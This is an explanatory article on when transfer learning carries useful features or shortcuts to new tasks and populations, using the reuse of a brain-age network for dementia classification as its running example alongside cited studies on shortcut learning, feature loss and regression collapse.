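# When transfer learning carries useful representations to new tasks and populations, and when it carries shortcuts

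## What is reused in transfer learning, and what is a shortcut?

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task and reusing part of it for another. It is most attractive when labelled examples of the second task are scarce. For example, researchers have tens of thousands of brain scans for which they know little beyond the person's age, and far fewer with a reliable diagnosis of dementia. They can train a network to predict age from the scans of healthy people, keep nearly all of it, and replace only its last step with one that separates people with dementia from people without.

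Suppose this classifier performs well where it was built, and a hospital in another country then adopts it. The scanners there are different, the patients may be older, and dementia may be rarer or more common. Whether the classifier still works depends largely on what it carried over from the first task. Its features may track the loss of brain tissue, which is related to both age and dementia. They may also track some trait of the images that happened to coincide with the diagnosis in the training data.

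### Representation, head and the ways of reusing them

Tan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, worked through a real version of this case, using a network that another group had pretrained on scans from 53,542 people. The network passes a three-dimensional scan through six blocks of filters and condenses it to 64 numbers. These numbers are the representation of the scan, and each of them is a feature. A final layer, the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

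predicted age = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₆₄h₆₄ + b

Here h₁ to h₆₄ are the features, w₁ to w₆₄ are the weights, and b is a constant. A head for dementia can have the same form with different weights, plus a function that converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Nothing in the network labels one feature as the size of a brain cavity and another as the sharpness of the image. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that the features have no readable meaning of their own, which makes it hard to tell what information a head uses.

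In this example, age prediction is the source task and dementia classification is the target task. Pretraining is training on the source task before any training on the target task. A foundation model is a network pretrained on data broad enough to support many different tasks. The age network is much narrower, but it is reused in the same way.

Reusing the network takes the least computation when its features are frozen, which means the researcher leaves the pretrained layers as they are and trains only a new head. With a linear head, this is called a linear probe, and in Tan and colleagues' case it leaves 65 numbers to learn, the 64 weights and the constant. Fine-tuning continues training on the target task with all or many of the pretrained weights free to change. For the age network, this means adjusting about 2.95 million numbers. Tan and colleagues began with smaller steps than they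 would use for a new network, so that the weights would stay close to their pretrained values. Training from scratch uses the same architecture and dementia data but starts from random weights. To show that transfer helped, researchers need a network trained from scratch as a baseline, because a reused network that scores well might have done just as well without pretraining. When reuse gives a worse result than training from scratch, it is called negative transfer.

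*A Cautionary Tale of Self-Supervised Learning for Imaging Biomarkers* (2026) describes a linear probe that predicts age from learned representations of scans in UK Biobank, a large British health study, with an average error of about four years. Subtracting a person's actual age from the predicted age gives the brain age gap. A 70-year-old whose predicted age is 76 has a gap of +6 years, and researchers commonly read a positive gap in an adult as a sign of accelerated ageing. The gap is the crudest form of reuse because it reduces all 64 learned features to a single number.

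Researchers mostly compare such versions by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. For example, a classifier might give two people with dementia scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy people scores of 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person, the patient scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 3/4, or 0.75. Chance performance corresponds to an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking to 1.

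The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner halved all four scores, the AUC would still be 0.75, but a hospital that refers everyone above 0.5 would now refer nobody. Tan and colleagues obtained AUCs of 0.70 with the brain age gap, 0.84 with frozen features, 0.93 with fine-tuning and 0.92 with training from scratch. The last two did not differ significantly.

### Shortcuts, encoded cues and cues that matter

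*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data similar to the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a simple network was trained to classify pictures of stars and moons. The stars in the training pictures were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned a rule about location, so it classified new pictures of the same kind well but could only guess when the shapes could appear anywhere.

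The training pictures fit at least three rules: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule a network has learned. Shape is the intended rule because of what the people who set the task wanted, not because of anything in the data. The same holds for another of Geirhos and colleagues' examples, a network that identifies cows by the grass around them. Grass is a good cue for cows on pasture, but relying on it is a shortcut because it fails for a cow on a beach.

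Discussions of shortcuts often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is only that the training data contain a spurious correlation, which is a link between a cue and the label that doesn't hold in general. Tan and colleagues' data contained one before balancing. Among participants who were either cognitively normal or had dementia, 61% of those in the Singapore cohort had dementia, compared with 14% in the Australian cohort. A network that could tell the cohorts apart by how the scans looked could have made a decent guess at the diagnosis without using any information about the brain. The researchers removed this link by matching patients with healthy participants by age and sex within each scanner model, which left equal numbers of both in every cohort.

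Cue encoding means that a cue can be recovered from a representation's features. Age is the clearest example, because the network's developers shaped the 64 features to encode it. The features still encode age after the two groups are matched, even though the groups' average ages then differ by less than a year and age is a very weak predictor of who has dementia.

Cue reliance means that a model's predictions depend on the cue. For example, a classifier might put a person's probability of dementia at 0.3 from one scan and 0.6 from a scan taken in a different scanner the same afternoon. The brain has not changed between the scans, so the classifier must be relying on something the scanner contributed.

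The difference between encoding and reliance can be calculated for a linear head. If a change of scanner shifts the features by d₁ to d₆₄, the head's sum shifts by w₁d₁ + … + w₆₄d₆₄, where w₁ to w₆₄ are the head's weights. The features encode the scanner if the shifts are large enough to detect, but the prediction changes only if this weighted sum is not zero. With two features, for example, a shift of (0, 3) does not change the sum of a head with weights (2, 0), but it adds 3 to the sum of a head with weights (2, 1), even though both heads use the same representation.

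A network can rely on an attribute only if that attribute can be read out from its features, but Glocker and colleagues showed that a successful read-out does not prove reliance. They froze networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and trained new heads to predict patients' self-reported race. On one dataset, the AUCs were 0.78 to 0.80. Features from a network trained only on everyday photographs gave 0.77 to 0.79, and those from a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. Neither of these two networks had learned anything from X-rays, so neither could have learned to use race in a diagnosis.

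Showing that a model relies on a cue requires changing or removing the cue, or testing on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the linearly readable information about sex, race and age from the frozen features of current foundation models for chest X-rays. Age groups then differed less in how often the classifier called sick patients healthy. This is some evidence that the classifier had relied on the erased information, but because they erased all three attributes together, it does not show which part the classifier had used.

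A shortcut may also come from the source task and persist after the network is adapted to the target task, which is known as bias transfer. For instance, the age network could have learned to detect a scanner trait that correlated with age in its training data, and a dementia head could then rely on that trait.

### How a new population can differ

A classifier that relies on such a trait may cause no problems for years, because it fails only when the data change. A distribution shift is any difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. Most obviously, the inputs can differ while the task stays the same. *Semi-supervised Deep Transfer for Regression without Domain Alignment* (2025) describes transferring a network that predicts age from UK Biobank, with 14,503 people averaging 52.7 years old, to an Indian cohort of 188 people averaging 66.

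The condition can also be more common in one population than another, which changes the chance that a flagged person has it, even if the classifier separates patients from healthy people equally well in both. Suppose it flags 90% of people with dementia and 10% of people without. In a sample made up half of patients, as in Tan and colleagues' matched data, nine out of ten flagged people have dementia, but in a population where one person in ten has it, only half of them do.

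The link between cue and label can also change. A scanner that was once in the memory clinic, and so mostly imaged patients with dementia, may now serve the whole hospital. A classifier that treats this scanner's mark as a sign of dementia will then raise false alarms, even though the scanner's images look the same as before.

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) divides shifts in another way, by whether the new data contain anything of a kind that the training data lacked. In its example, a network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs in which 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors. If the proportions reverse, the network is likely to do badly, because it has probably come to rely on the setting. This shift is in-support, because the training data did contain some outdoor cats and indoor dogs.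 If all the training photographs were taken in daytime and the new ones at night, the shift is out-of-support, because the training data contained no photographs with night lighting.

A change in the frequency of dementia, or in its link with a scanner, is in-support if the scans are of kinds found in the training data. In practice, moving to a new population usually mixes in-support and out-of-support shifts. The UK Biobank participants in the example above were between 44 and 80 years old, and the Indian participants were between 46 and 88. By age, a 66-year-old from the Indian cohort is within the support of the training data and an 85-year-old is outside it, but a different scanner could put both outside.

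### Two questions with separate answers

To find out whether features help with a new task, researchers can compare the reused network with one trained from scratch, on data from the same people. This comparison doesn't show whether performance holds in a new population. That requires external validation, which means testing on data from an institution or population that supplied no training data.

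Tan and colleagues' AUCs measure only transfer to a new task. Their participants came from three continents, but the researchers divided the people from each scanner model between training and testing, so the dementia classifiers were never tested on an unfamiliar scanner. Studies in the field usually have this kind of limitation. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies and could confirm independent external validation in 173.

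Transferred features may or may not support the new task, and performance may or may not hold up on data from elsewhere. All four combinations occur. EAGLE, a pathology foundation model fine-tuned to predict a cancer mutation from microscope slides, did well on both counts. According to Phuntsho and colleagues, it reached an AUC of 0.847 internally and 0.870 at outside centres. The features evidently support the task, though these figures alone do not show that a network trained from scratch would have done worse. RETFound, a foundation model for images of the retina, did well on its new task but less well on data from elsewhere. After fine-tuning on one dataset, it scored 0.943 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.822 on a different one. The second score is still far above chance, but a hospital that expected the first would find that the model performed worse than expected.

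The age network shows the reverse. When it was published, it predicted age on unfamiliar scanners better than any rival, and it was off by 4.4 years on average for Tan and colleagues' healthy participants, none of whom were in its pretraining data. But for classifying dementia, starting from this network was not significantly better than training from scratch. Pacheco, de Oliveira and colleagues (2023), in *Does pre-training on brain-related tasks results in better … biomarkers?*, had already found that networks that predicted age more accurately in healthy people did not yield more reliable markers of disease.

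Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that failed in two ways. Its features had little to do with pneumonia, and it performed poorly on scans from new hospitals. It identified the hospital behind each X-ray, for example from a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital. This is not strictly a case of reuse, since the network was trained for pneumonia from the start, but anyone who reused its features for another lung disease would have been using features that identified the hospital.

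What transfers, and what is a shortcut, also depends on how one reuses the network. In another comparison in Phuntsho and colleagues' review, training a new head on RETFound's frozen features gave an AUC of 0.933 on one retinal dataset and 0.799 on an external one. Partial fine-tuning of the same pretrained model gave 0.869 and 0.595 on the same two datasets.

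## Which features does the first task leave in the network?

A new head can use only the features that pretraining leaves in the network. If a network trained to estimate age has discarded some sign of dementia because it didn't improve the estimate, no head trained on the network's frozen features can recover that sign. Which features remain depends partly on the depth of the layer, which was the first factor researchers measured.

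### General early layers, specific late layers

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split the 1,000 object classes in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied and froze the lowest layers of one network, added new random layers on top, and trained the new layers on the half that network had not been trained on. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the network's original half.

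A network trained from scratch on one half reached 62.5% accuracy. Networks that reused the first two layers of a network trained on the other half did almost as well, so those layers were general, at least for these two tasks. In image networks, the first layer usually detects edges and patches of colour, whatever the labels are. Copying three layers lowered accuracy slightly, and copying four to seven lowered it more.

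The control showed that this loss has two causes. The researchers split a network, froze the lower layers and trained new upper layers on the same task. Accuracy still fell when the split was in the middle, particularly after layer 4 or 5. Neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other while training together, and the new upper layers could not recover that fit with the lower ones frozen. This cause is unrelated to what the features represent. When the split was after layer 6 or 7, the control lost almost no accuracy, so most of the transfer loss there came from features that had become specific to the source classes.

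Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the loss in accuracy. The fine-tuned networks were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than those trained only on the target half, even though that half held about 645,000 images. The control networks, which trained for just as long, did not show this gain. Transfer worked less well when the researchers put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other.

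### Why training can drop a useful feature

These experiments show where features become specific, but not why a network would lose one that another task needs. In *These Are Not All the Features You Are Looking For* (2025, revised 2026), Yang, Zhang and Bottou argue that training favours a small set of features because it builds a feature only if doing so reduces the error on the source task. If the network already has features that carry the same information about the source labels, another one reduces the error very little, and training may never build it. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, strengthens this tendency by pruning features in the inner layers that do not quickly help reduce the error.

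An easy shortcut can add an unwanted feature to the network and also keep the intended one from developing. In a yes-or-no task with the usual loss, an example changes the weight on feature hⱼ in proportion to (y − p)hⱼ, where y is the true label (0 or 1) and p is the predicted probability. For an X-ray of a sick patient, y is 1 and p starts at about 0.5, so y − p is about 0.5. If the network then learns a hospital's mark and this alone raises p to 0.95, y − p falls to 0.05. The weight on a feature that detects the disease itself now changes about a tenth as much as it would have at the start. Pezeshki and colleagues described this effect in 2021 as gradient starvation, and Yang and colleagues connect their argument to it.

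Including the target task in the pretraining data might seem to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues constructed a counterexample with four small tasks, in which the network can compute only two features, h₁ and h₂. Each task contains three of four possible points, and a point has the same label wherever it occurs. Suppose that tasks 1 to 4 make up 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 of the pretraining mixture:

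| Point (h₁, h₂) | Label | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Share of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.325 |
| (−1, 0) | + | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.175 |
| (0, 1) | − | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.275 |
| (0, −1) | − | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.225 |

The share of (−1, 0), for example, is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.175. The two positive points lie left and right of the centre, and the two negative points lie above and below it. No straight line separates them, so a linear head must get at least one point wrong. It makes the fewest errors by misclassifying only (−1, 0), the point with the smallest share. The rule "positive if h₁ is greater than 0.5" does this and is right 82.5% of the time. It doesn't use h₂, and no linear rule that does is more accurate. A network that keeps only the features required for this accuracy will therefore keep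 h₁ and drop h₂.

We now freeze this network and train a new linear head for each task. In task 1 the positive point has h₁ = 1 and the negative points have h₁ = 0, so a cut-off at 0.5 solves it. In task 2 the positive point has h₁ = −1, and the rule "positive if h₁ is less than −0.5" solves it. Task 3 has a negative point at h₁ = 0 and positive points on both sides, at −1 and 1. The best single cut-off gets one of the positive points wrong, and each is a quarter of the task, so accuracy can't exceed 75%. Task 4 has the same limit. A single cut-off on h₂ would have solved both tasks.

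A task's share of the pretraining data does not determine how well a new head can solve it. Task 2 made up a tenth of the mixture, and the pretrained head got half of it wrong, yet a new head solves it completely. Task 3 was three times as common, but a new head reaches only 75% accuracy on it. If the weights were 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 instead, the point with the least weight would be (0, −1), the network would keep h₂, and tasks 1 and 2 would be the ones limited to 75%.

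The network drops h₂ even though h₂ carries some information about the labels. Its covariance with the label over the mixture is −0.05 (counting the labels as +1 and −1), compared with 0.15 for h₁. Yang and colleagues prove that a feature correlated with the label in one task stays correlated in almost every mixture. A head fitted by least squares would give h₂ a weight about a third the size of the weight on h₁. The data alone therefore don't force the network to drop h₂. The example also needs the assumption that training prefers few features, which Yang and colleagues support with earlier work on large training steps but do not prove.

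### What the argument assumes

The limit of 75% applies only to linear reuse. A head that could square h₁ would get 1 for both positive points and 0 for both negative ones, and would solve all four tasks without h₂. Yang and colleagues extend their argument to fine-tuning by assuming that the weights hardly move. If fine-tuning changes each weight wⱼ by a small amount Δⱼ, then approximately

new output = old output + Δ₁ ∂f/∂w₁ + Δ₂ ∂f/∂w₂ + …

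where ∂f/∂wⱼ is the rate at which the pretrained network's output f changes with wⱼ. These rates are fixed functions of the input, so fine-tuning only chooses how much of each to add, as a linear head does with features. With a large target dataset and long training, the weights can move far enough for the approximation to fail, and the network can then learn features that pretraining left out. Fine-tuning on a few hundred scans is closer to the case that the argument covers.

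Yang and colleagues also assume that the network still makes errors on the pretraining data. If it made none on the mixture, it would make none on any of the four tasks, since each has a positive share, and there would be nothing left to transfer. But an absence of pretraining errors guarantees success only on tasks in the mixture. A network that predicted the age of healthy people perfectly might not separate people with dementia from people without it, because its pretraining data included no dementia labels.

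### What joining several networks recovers

If training keeps a partly arbitrary selection of features, networks that start from different random weights should keep different selections. In an experiment published in 2023 and cited by Yang and colleagues, Zhang and Bottou trained four copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, separately on ImageNet. They joined the four representations and fed them to a linear head, which reached 46.6% accuracy on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species. A single network with about as many weights as the four together reached 37.3%, and one ordinary ResNet-50 reached 37.9%.

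On ImageNet itself, the joined networks scored 78.2% and the large single network scored 77.6%. So the additional features, which the large single network did not learn, were nearly redundant for the source task but useful for another one, as the argument predicts.

Training four networks normally takes four times as much computation as training one, so Yang and colleagues ran a new experiment that kept the total roughly constant. They compared one ResNet-50 trained for 450,000 steps with groups of networks that shared 400,000 steps. Five networks trained for 80,000 steps each reached 46.2% on iNaturalist, against 33.7% for the single network, and 77.1% against 71.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On ImageNet the five were slightly worse, at 77.8% against 78.4%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from variety, since the joined representation is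 also five times as wide and each network trained for less time. Running five networks on every new image also takes about five times as much computation as running one.

Yang and colleagues' evidence from genetics is weaker. They cite a comparison by Xu and colleagues, in which a workflow that trained models directly on each task averaged 0.761 on a set of genomic benchmarks, while the best pretrained model averaged 0.725. Features missing from the pretrained model could explain the gap, but two ordinary networks trained directly on the same tasks averaged only 0.694 and 0.680, so direct training evidently doesn't guarantee better features.

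### How much survives when the tasks are unrelated

In practice, researchers rarely know how closely two tasks are related. Mohamud and Brink (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Task and Feature Correlations*, built images that let them set this relationship exactly. Each image shows two digits side by side. The source task is to name the left digit, and the target task is to name the right one. With probability β the right digit is the same as the left, and otherwise it is random, so β is the correlation between the two labels.

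The researchers froze the source network and trained a new output layer to name the right digit. The layer's accuracy rose steadily with β. At the highest β, the two digits are always the same, so a network that can name one can name the other. When β is 0, the right half of the image is useless for the source task, so if the network kept only features useful for that task, the new layer's accuracy would be 10%, the same as guessing.

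The new head did better than that. Mohamud and Brink set all of the source network's initial weights for the right half to zero, so that it started with no information about the second digit. A new head on their fully connected network still reached about 49% when both digits were handwritten, and about 20% when the right one came from a photograph of a house number, because training had slightly changed the zero weights. Results were similar with ordinary random initial weights. The features of Glocker and colleagues' random network also revealed patients' race without any training. A head can therefore use information that training never removed, as well as what training selected.

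Because of these leftovers, the four-task example, where h₂ disappears completely, can't be taken too literally. But 49% is a poor score for handwritten digits, which the same kind of network recognised with about 98% accuracy when trained on them directly. Retraining more layers improved accuracy considerably at low correlations, where it was better to reuse only the lower layers, but made less difference at high correlations. Mohamud and Brink hypothesise that the number of layers that need retraining might indicate how closely two tasks are related.

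They also trained a network to tell dogs from cats and found that, unchanged, it could separate pictures of camels from beds and cattle from beds well. On coffee and coins it did slightly worse than guessing until they trained a new output layer. They attribute the success with camels, cattle and beds to the backgrounds, because dogs, camels and cattle mostly appear outdoors, while cats and beds appear indoors. They did not test this by changing the backgrounds, and a camel may look more like a dog than a bed does. But if they are right, the transfer succeeded because of a shortcut, and a high score on the second task would not be evidence that anything the network learned about animals had transferred.

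### When reuse beats training from scratch

Even closely related features may not be worth reusing if there is enough target data to learn better ones. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) used a model simple enough to solve exactly to work out when reuse is worthwhile. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and the correct answer in each task is a weighted sum of them. Each task's weights form a direction in d-dimensional space, and the angle θ between the source and target directions measures how different the tasks are. The tasks are identical at 0° and have nothing in common at 90°.

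The network in this model has several layers but no non-linear steps, starts from very small weights, and has unlimited source data. Under these conditions pretraining shrinks the whole representation to the source direction, so every feature becomes a multiple of the source prediction. A new head on the frozen features can then capture only the part of the target task that lies along that direction. Its error approaches sin²θ, however much target data it gets, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. Training from scratch has no such floor, but it needs data to pin down all d weights. With n target examples, n smaller than d, and no noise in the labels, its error is 1 − n/d. Frozen features therefore win when

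n/d < cos²θ

For instance, with d = 500 and an angle of 45°, cos²θ is 0.5, and frozen features are better with fewer than 250 examples. Tahir and colleagues also derived the error of fine-tuning, which in the same noise-free case is (1 − n/d)(2 − 2 cos θ). Their formulas, which are exact when n and d are very large, give these errors for d = 500:

| Angle between tasks | Target examples | From scratch | Frozen features | Fine-tuning |
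|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 100 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 45° | 400 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 75° | 100 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.19 |
| 75° | 400 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

At 45°, both forms of reuse help with 100 examples, but with 400 only fine-tuning helps. At 75°, every form of reuse causes negative transfer. Fine-tuning beats training from scratch when the angle is below 60° and n is smaller than d. Once n exceeds d, it reaches the same solution as training from scratch, regardless of the pretrained weights.

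When labels are noisy and n is close to d, an unregularised network trained from scratch fits the noise and its error becomes very large. With a noise variance of 0.04, d = 500 and n = 510, the formula gives an error of 2, while frozen features from a completely unrelated task give 1. Useless features can therefore appear to help when the baseline is badly tuned. In Tahir and colleagues' simulations, this advantage disappeared when they gave the network trained from scratch suitable weight decay.

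The exact boundaries are specific to this model, and a hospital couldn't use them to decide how many scans to collect. But Tahir and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a two-layer non-linear network, where they varied how many of the target task's hidden features were missing from the source task. Their theory also assumes that both tasks draw inputs from the same population, so it does not cover transfer to a new population.

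In that theory, measures of how much two datasets differ did not predict whether transfer would help, because the outcome depended on which features the network had learned. Networks that specialised less completely during pretraining could do better. In simulations with non-linear networks, an intermediate degree of feature learning avoided negative transfer altogether.

### What predicting a single number does to the last layer

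A whole representation can shrink to one direction in a network without non-linear steps, and something very similar happens in ordinary networks trained to predict a number. This matters for the age network because age is a single number.

Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, call it neural regression collapse. When a network learns to predict n numbers at once, its last-layer features end up in a space of only n dimensions, the same one that the head's weights span. With a single number, they end up on a line. For a training example i whose true value is yᵢ, the features in the researchers' mathematical model are

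hᵢ = k(yᵢ − ȳ)w

where ȳ is the average value in the training data, w is the list of the head's weights, and k is a positive constant. An example's position on the line depends only on how far its value is from the average.

Suppose a network has two features, with w = (2, 1) and k = 0.1, and the average age in the training data is 60. All 70-year-olds in the training data have the features (2, 1), and all 50-year-olds have (−2, −1). A new head with weights (1, 3) gives them sums of 5 and −5. Another head may stretch, shrink or reverse this scale, but it can't distinguish a 70-year-old with dementia from one without. The same would hold for 64 features. After complete collapse, a linear probe for dementia could use only a scan's position on the age scale.

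Andriopoulos and colleagues derived this result by treating the features as numbers that training can set freely, as if the layers below could produce any representation. The result holds only if the penalties on the features and on the head's weights are both above zero and their product is smaller than the variance of the target. If the product is larger, the best solution sets all features and weights to zero and predicts the average for everyone. With no penalty, there are infinitely many equally good solutions that don't collapse. In experiments on six datasets, including one of about 25,000 face photographs labelled with age, collapse appeared with a small amount of weight decay but not without it.

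Both the formula and these measurements also concern training examples. If an age network was trained only on healthy people, a scan from someone with dementia could fall off the line in a way that a new head can use. Collapse is also rarely complete in practice, and a head trained on enough examples can amplify a small remaining variation. Tan and colleagues' frozen features separated dementia better than the brain age gap did, which suggests that their age network had kept more than one direction.

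Collapse can extend below the last layer. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) measured the share of each layer's feature variance that lies outside its k main directions, where k is the number of values the network predicts. For age, k is 1, so a share of 0.02 would mean that 98% of the variance lies along one line. In their networks, including one that predicted age from faces, the layers near the output were the most likely to collapse, while earlier layers still varied in many directions. A researcher who suspects collapse can therefore take features from an earlier layer, which also fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that the last layers are the most specific to the first task.

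A network can perform well on the source task whether or not it has collapsed. Rangamani and Unal used different amounts of weight decay to train networks on images from a driving simulator. The networks trained with little or no weight decay had low training and test errors but didn't collapse. Two networks could therefore predict age equally well but differ greatly in what else their features contain.

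Adding more targets preserves more directions only if the targets carry different information. When Rangamani and Unal trained a network on four measurements of the running time of the same computation, its features collapsed to about one dimension rather than four. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that when networks predict several numbers, their collapsed features often have fewer independent ways of varying, including along curves, than the targets do. The networks where this happened generalised worse, even on the task they were trained for.

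Stopping pretraining early may also preserve more features, since collapse develops during training and directions left over from the random initial weights have less time to shrink. But a network stopped early may not yet have learned features that take longer to develop, and Yang and colleagues count early stopping among the practices that keep representations sparse. Their joined networks can't show whether stopping early helps, because they differ from the single network in number as well as in training time. A direct test would be to save one age network at several points during pretraining and train the same dementia head on each version.

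## Do features learned by predicting a number help a related classification task?

Researchers pretrain networks to predict age because ages are far easier to obtain than diagnoses. Tan and colleagues had 1,848 suitable scans for their two diagnostic tasks, about one for every 29 people in the age network's pretraining data. However, training a network to predict a single number can push its features towards a single line, which is a reason to doubt that age is a good source task.

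Age is also closely related to the disease. Tan and colleagues note that it is the strongest risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, the kind of dementia they studied, and that about half of Americans aged 95 or over have it. They also cite a 2019 study in which Kaufmann and colleagues compared the brain age gaps of patients and healthy people for nine disorders. The average gaps differed by 1.03 standard deviations for dementia, 0.51 for schizophrenia and 0.10 for depression. If the gaps are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a difference of d standard deviations corresponds to

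AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This gives AUCs of about 0.77 for dementia, 0.64 for schizophrenia and 0.53 for depression. If age pretraining helps with any brain disorder, it should help with dementia.

But a network trained directly on an outcome usually predicts it better than one trained on a stand-in, even when the stand-in is one of its causes. Tan and colleagues give the example of lead exposure, which lowers intelligence but has a correlation of only 0.12 with it. Lead exposure therefore accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in intelligence scores, and a network trained to estimate it would predict intelligence poorly.

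### The early claims and their baselines

Bashyam, Erus and colleagues (2020), in *MRI signatures of brain age and disease over the lifespan*, made an influential case for age pretraining. They trained a network called DeepBrainNet on 11,729 scans of healthy people aged 3 to 95. The network estimates an age from each of 80 flat slices of a scan and takes the median. Its average error was 3.7 years, which rose to 4.1 years when they left one study out of training and tested the network on that study's 2,739 participants.

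To classify diseases, the researchers replaced the network's final layers and trained only the new ones for one pass through the data. The new layers start from random weights and need large corrections at first, which could have disturbed the pretrained weights if those had not been frozen. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network. For comparison, they did the same with a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

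| Patients compared with healthy people | AUC after age pretraining | AUC after ImageNet pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.910 | 0.893 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 0.743 | 0.645 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.791 | 0.774 |

Training on brain scans had the clearest advantage over training on photographs for mild cognitive impairment, which means problems with memory or thinking that fall short of dementia. But the comparison can't show that the advantage came from predicting age, because another task on the same scans might have worked equally well.

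It also lacks the most important baseline, a network trained from scratch. Bashyam and colleagues tried to train one, but for every disease the training failed to converge in at least one of the five divisions of the data, so they had no AUC to report. They still concluded that age pretraining gives more accurate classifiers than training directly on patients. The failure to converge shows only that this network did not train reliably with these settings. Tan and colleagues later reached an AUC of 0.92 by training a different network from scratch. Two thirds of their participants came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), the North American study that also supplied Bashyam and colleagues' Alzheimer's patients.

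In *A Practical Alzheimer's Disease Classifier via Brain Imaging-Based Deep Learning on 85,721 Samples*, Lu and colleagues (2022) started from a network trained to classify people's sex, a label about as easy to obtain as age. Sex isn't linked to the loss of brain tissue the way age is. If it works as a source task, some of the benefit of age pretraining may come from features that a network would learn from any large collection of brain scans. Tan and colleagues list this classifier among those that performed better than theirs, but point out that these studies often had much more training data, so the higher scores can't be attributed to pretraining alone.

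Leonardsen and colleagues (2022), who built the age network that Tan and colleagues reused, trained new classifiers on its frozen features and obtained an average AUC of 0.83 for dementia. The features predicted some disorders better than the brain age gap did, so the gap evidently discards useful information. But outperforming the gap is much easier than outperforming a network trained directly on patients.

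### Removing age as a shortcut

Tan and colleagues supplied the missing comparison, using participants from ADNI and from the Australian and Singapore cohorts. Before matching, the 717 people with dementia were on average 75.0 years old, with a standard deviation of 7.64 years. The 1,553 cognitively normal people averaged 71.9, with a standard deviation of 6.71. If both sets of ages are roughly normal, ranking people by age alone gives

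AUC = Φ((75.0 − 71.9)/√(7.64² + 6.71²)) = Φ(0.305) ≈ 0.62

A network could therefore do better than chance by estimating only age. The pretrained age network is especially suited to this because its features already encode age. On unmatched data, it might have beaten a network trained from scratch even if its features were no better for detecting dementia.

Age is a risk factor for dementia, and a doctor would reasonably take it into account, but the doctor knows a patient's age without a scan. A classifier that uses age also loses part of its accuracy in a clinic where patients with and without dementia are equally old.

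Matching by age and sex left 636 people in each group, with average ages of 74.2 and 73.3. The same calculation then gives an AUC of 0.53. The 0.9-year difference is still statistically detectable (p = 0.031), so matching removed nearly all of the age cue. It also excluded 917 of the healthy participants. Bashyam and colleagues describe the controls for their depression patients as matched but don't say this of the controls for their Alzheimer's patients, so age may have contributed to their AUC of 0.91 for Alzheimer's.

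### The same patients with and without age pretraining

Tan and colleagues randomly split the 1,272 matched people 50 times, each time using 64% for training, 16% for deciding when to stop training and 20% for testing.

The brain age gap did poorly, with an AUC of 0.70, but the main reason was not that the age network misjudged the ages of healthy people in the new cohorts. Fine-tuning the network to predict the ages of the cohorts' healthy participants reduced its average error from 4.4 to 3.5 years. The gap's AUC then rose only to 0.71, which was not a significant improvement (p = 0.44).

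The gap is also not specific to dementia. Dular and Špiclin (2024), in *Analysis of Brain Age Gap across Subject Cohorts and Prediction Model Architectures*, trained five kinds of network to predict age, and with all five the gap was raised in people with diabetes and in people with multiple sclerosis. A raised gap in a single patient could therefore have several explanations. The size of the gap depended on the network. For diabetes, the average ranged from 0.79 to 2.13 years, and the highest figure came from the architecture that Tan and colleagues used.

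The frozen features' AUC of 0.84 is close to Leonardsen and colleagues' 0.83, so Tan and colleagues probably reused the network correctly. But that AUC is significantly lower than the 0.92 from training from scratch and the 0.93 after fine-tuning.

Tan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the frozen features fell short. Predicting age may not require the features that best identify dementia, or the scanners and participants may have differed too much from those in the pretraining data. Their results can't distinguish between these reasons, because fine-tuning and training from scratch both fit the features to the new task and the new scans at the same time.

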